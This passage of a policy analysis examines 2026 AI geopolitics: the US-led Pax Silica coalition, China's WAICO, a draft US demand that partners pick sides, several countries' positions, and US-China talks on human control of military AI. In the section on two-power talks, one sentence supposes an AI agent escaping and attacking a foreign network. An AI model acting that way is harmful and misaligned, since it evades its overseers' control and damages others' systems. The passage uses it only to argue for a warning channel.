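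The Chinese offer may become less generous. China's main attraction for many countries is its open-weight models, but Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of its leading models. Access to American models is also uncertain. Financial Express reports that the US government applied export controls to two of Anthropic's newest models in June. A government that depended on only one of the two powers would be exposed to decisions like these.

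The European Union wants to be more than a customer of either. In its International Digital Strategy of June 2025, it aimed to make European technology more competitive, improve security, and shape global digital rules with a network of partners. It has an unusually strong interest in rules because it has already passed its own, which American officials often regard as an obstacle. Britain has gone further towards the American position by refusing to sign the Paris statement and joining Washington's supply-chain group, but it also runs a large testing institute whose work depends on international cooperation.

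India wants to speak for developing countries without following China. It hosted the AI summit in February 2026 and signed the American supply-chain declaration the same week. At the signing, the Indian and American governments also promised regulation that would favour innovation. *United States and India sign Pax Silica Declaration* (News India Times, 2026), which gives the American account, contrasts this with "restrictive, fear-based" rules elsewhere.

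India is nevertheless a member of BRICS and hosted its summit in September. Sytnik notes that the summit's declaration welcomed China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO. She thinks India might join WAICO if it proved truly multilateral and gave its members influence over decisions, and that the question could come up when China chairs BRICS in 2027.

Most other developing countries want the chips, electricity, models and trained people they need to use AI. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said in Shanghai in July that no country should remain "only a consumer" of the technology. American companies sell the best chips and many of the most capable closed models, while China offers cheap open models and training. A country could sensibly run a Chinese model on American chips, so it has good reason to want relations with both powers.

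### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The American group is called Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and advanced manufacturing. States join by signing a declaration that is not legally binding, and in return they get access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects.

India was the tenth signatory, in February 2026. By October there were 25, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from RUSI, a London security institute. A looser group of 35 countries and regions signed a joint statement on AI opportunities in June, which expresses a shared vision with the United States but requires little of its signatories.

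Pax Silica is a different kind of club from the Global Partnership on AI. Its ten founding members include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, so it evidently does not require members to be democracies. It seems to choose countries that have something useful for the supply chain and are willing to align with Washington.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, in which they affirm that economic security is fundamental to national security and resolve to set up working groups. Five are planned, on pro-innovation regulation; AI adoption; supply chains; safe harbours and security hubs; and the security and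 resilience of AI itself.

The signatories agreed to protect sensitive technologies from theft or acquisition by "hostile actors". *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) notes that they did not name China. China was clearly the target, however. On the same day, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not form "exclusive groupings". Her government had used similar language in 2023.

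The declaration created nothing that could replace an AI safety body. One Pax Silica working group may deal with model security, and WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) reports that participants discussed what the groups could produce within six months. But the members have not agreed to limit or test their own frontier models. Pax Silica is mainly about who gets the inputs needed to build AI, while WAICO focuses on training, standards and access to finished systems.

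### The draft letter asking partners to choose

In August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter asking partners to choose between the American and Chinese groups. Officials addressed the draft to the 35 signatories of the June statement and wrote that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". They didn't mention China, but an anonymous American official said the message was that "you can't have it both ways". According to the Reuters story, carried by AsiaOne as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the administration would exclude states from the American coalition if they also joined the Chinese one.

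Reuters reviewed the draft and spoke to an official about it, so its existence is fairly well established. The State Department declined to comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". But the draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the government would send it or whether the wording would change. Other newspapers mostly repeated the Reuters story, so they do not confirm it independently. After the BRICS summit in September, Sytnik still described the warning as a draft political demand, not an established procedure for expelling anyone.

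The administration has reason to worry about members that are close to China. If Pax Silica partners share sensitive technology or plan export controls together, one of them could pass what it learns to China. A country might also take American investment and then let Chinese companies use the resulting data centre.

WAICO membership is weak evidence of either danger. The body's founding agreement covers civilian AI and does not require members to hand over technology or leave other groups. A government could share secrets with Beijing without joining, or join for the training while carefully guarding its American chips. The United States could address the danger more directly by setting conditions on the chips, as it did in the November rule, and checking that data centres meet them.

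The demand could also cost Washington members. Suppose that three countries value the two groups as follows, in invented units:

| Country | Value of the American group | Value of the Chinese group | Its choice if it can join only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | American |
| B | 4 | 3 | American |
| C | 2 | 5 | Chinese |

If countries may belong to both groups, all three join both and gain 22 in total. If they must choose one, they gain only 15, and the United States keeps A and B but loses C. It comes out ahead only if keeping A and B out of China's group is worth more to it than C's membership. China could respond by raising its offer to B from 3 to 5, and B would then switch.

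That kind of bidding might be good for B, but it would not make AI safer. A sponsor that needs members has little reason to ask them for burdensome safety promises, especially if its competitor asks for none.

### Kazakhstan, Singapore, Bangladesh and Kenya

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, when its AI minister signed in Washington. Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Its government said the American partnership could bring investment, technology transfer and AI infrastructure, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. At the Shanghai conference, Tokayev stood next to Xi for the group photograph and spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. According to RUSI, Kazakhstan joined both bodies because it needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules.

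In October Kazakhstan was still the only country known to belong to both groups. The ten signatories in San Francisco were the countries that made up all of Pax Silica in February. None of the fifteen or so that joined later signed, so Kazakhstan's absence does not show that Washington was punishing it.

Kazakhstan also has some bargaining power. American officials welcomed it for its large reserves of critical minerals, at a time when China dominates the supply of many of them. Expelling Kazakhstan would set an example for others, but it could push those minerals towards China, which is what Pax Silica is supposed to prevent.

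Singapore would be a harder case for Washington. It belongs to Pax Silica and the network of safety institutes, and it signed the San Francisco Declaration. Sytnik reports that it was also considering an invitation to join WAICO. If it accepted, the United States would have to exclude a founding member and important centre of the chip trade, or admit that the rule had exceptions. Perhaps the draft was meant mostly for undecided governments like Singapore's.

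Bangladesh chose observer status in WAICO. That status could suit countries that want to avoid a quarrel with Washington, because the American drafters objected to "membership" of a conflicting initiative. But the anonymous official complained about countries "signing up" to China's vision, and may not have cared much whether they were members or observers.

Kenya has signed the WAICO agreement and belongs to the safety-institute network, alongside the United States. The draft letter, as Reuters described it, concerned Pax Silica, so it would not affect Kenya's place in the network. The two memberships hardly overlap, since Kenya can learn how to test models in the network, while WAICO offers training and help in applying them.

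Kenya's position is also useful to other countries. The network doesn't include China, so a Kenyan official who attends both bodies could bring the network's published testing methods to WAICO and report on how well they work there. If Washington demanded exclusive membership in the network too, it would lose one of the few regular links between the two camps.

The other large countries absent from WAICO have responded to the competition differently. Sytnik notes that the United Arab Emirates joined Pax Silica, that Saudi Arabia relies on direct agreements with American companies, and that Egypt seems to be keeping its options open. Countries with enough money can buy what they need without joining either group. Kazakhstan and Kenya have fewer alternatives, so a demand to choose would harm them more.

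### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are also talking to each other while they compete for partners. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

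The two governments described the agreement differently from the start. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) reports that the Chinese statement used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If American officials mean only very advanced systems and Chinese officials mean AI in general, they could have trouble agreeing on the agenda, though the difference in name may not matter much.

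It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its November deadline. The warning channel was not yet working in mid-November. The leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November, in a meeting of about an hour that also covered trade, farming and Iran.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the result the next day. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said both sides had agreed that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The second promise is much narrower, because it would allow a drone to pick its own target as long as a person had approved the wider operation. The first would require a human to be involved in choosing the target too.

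The Chinese account was vaguer. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm a specific military limit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but without a list of them it is hard to know whether the agreement covered more than human control.

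In November 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. If Bessent is right, the new understanding extends that principle to other military operations. Neither government has said how the other could verify its compliance. Verification would be very difficult because an outsider can't easily tell whether an officer or a program gave an order.

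The meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best chip, remained the most advanced China could buy, and that the United States was tightening limits on remote access. So China did not get what it most wants from Washington on AI. That makes the talks simpler, but it also gives Beijing less reason to accept a burdensome limit on its own models.

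### Whether two powers should settle matters first

One argument for starting with two countries is that almost any agreement to restrain frontier developers would need both the United States and China. Two governments can also move faster, because they can keep talks confidential and don't have to satisfy every delegation.

Some tasks require only the United States and China. A warning that an American AI agent has escaped and attacked a Chinese network should reach Beijing within minutes, and the two governments should not wait for a conference to decide what form such warnings take. A working channel would also make other countries safer, because they would suffer in a conflict that began with a mistake.

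The history of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to this order. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other governments then won changes, including a review of the treaty every five years and a promise by the nuclear powers to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Most states eventually joined, but India never did and still objects that the treaty favours countries that already had the bomb. The two powers could start an AI agreement in the same way, if other states had a real chance to change the draft.

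The Copenhagen climate conference of 2009 is a warning of what can happen when a few powers settle terms without the others. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa worked out the main terms of an accord among themselves. When they brought it to the full conference, several governments that had been left out objected, and the conference only "took note" of it. Most countries later associated themselves with the accord, but it never became the treaty that many had hoped for.

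A more basic objection is that Washington and Beijing might protect themselves at the expense of others. They could, for example, agree to stop any new country from developing frontier AI while only lightly restricting their own companies. They could also restrict open-weight models, which would reduce misuse but take away the systems that poorer countries can most easily afford. Each restriction might be justified, but Kenyans or Indians should not have to rely on those two governments to weigh their interests fairly.

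The two powers would also soon have to bring in others if they wanted to limit the supply of chips, because the most advanced chips come from Taiwan and the machines that make them come from the Netherlands.

Talks between two leaders are also fragile. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, and a successor might not feel bound by an understanding that was never written into a treaty. Because the same meetings also cover tariffs and soybeans, the leaders could trade an AI agreement for concessions on either. Sytnik similarly worries that Beijing might use WAICO as a bargaining chip with Washington while claiming to represent the global South.

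These objections apply much more to some subjects than to others. The two governments have good reason to set up a warning channel or restrict their own military use of AI without waiting for other countries. They have much less right to set limits that would bind those countries, which should take part before the text is final. The two governments were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, where the European Union, India, Brazil, South Korea and other governments with a strong interest in AI would normally have seats.
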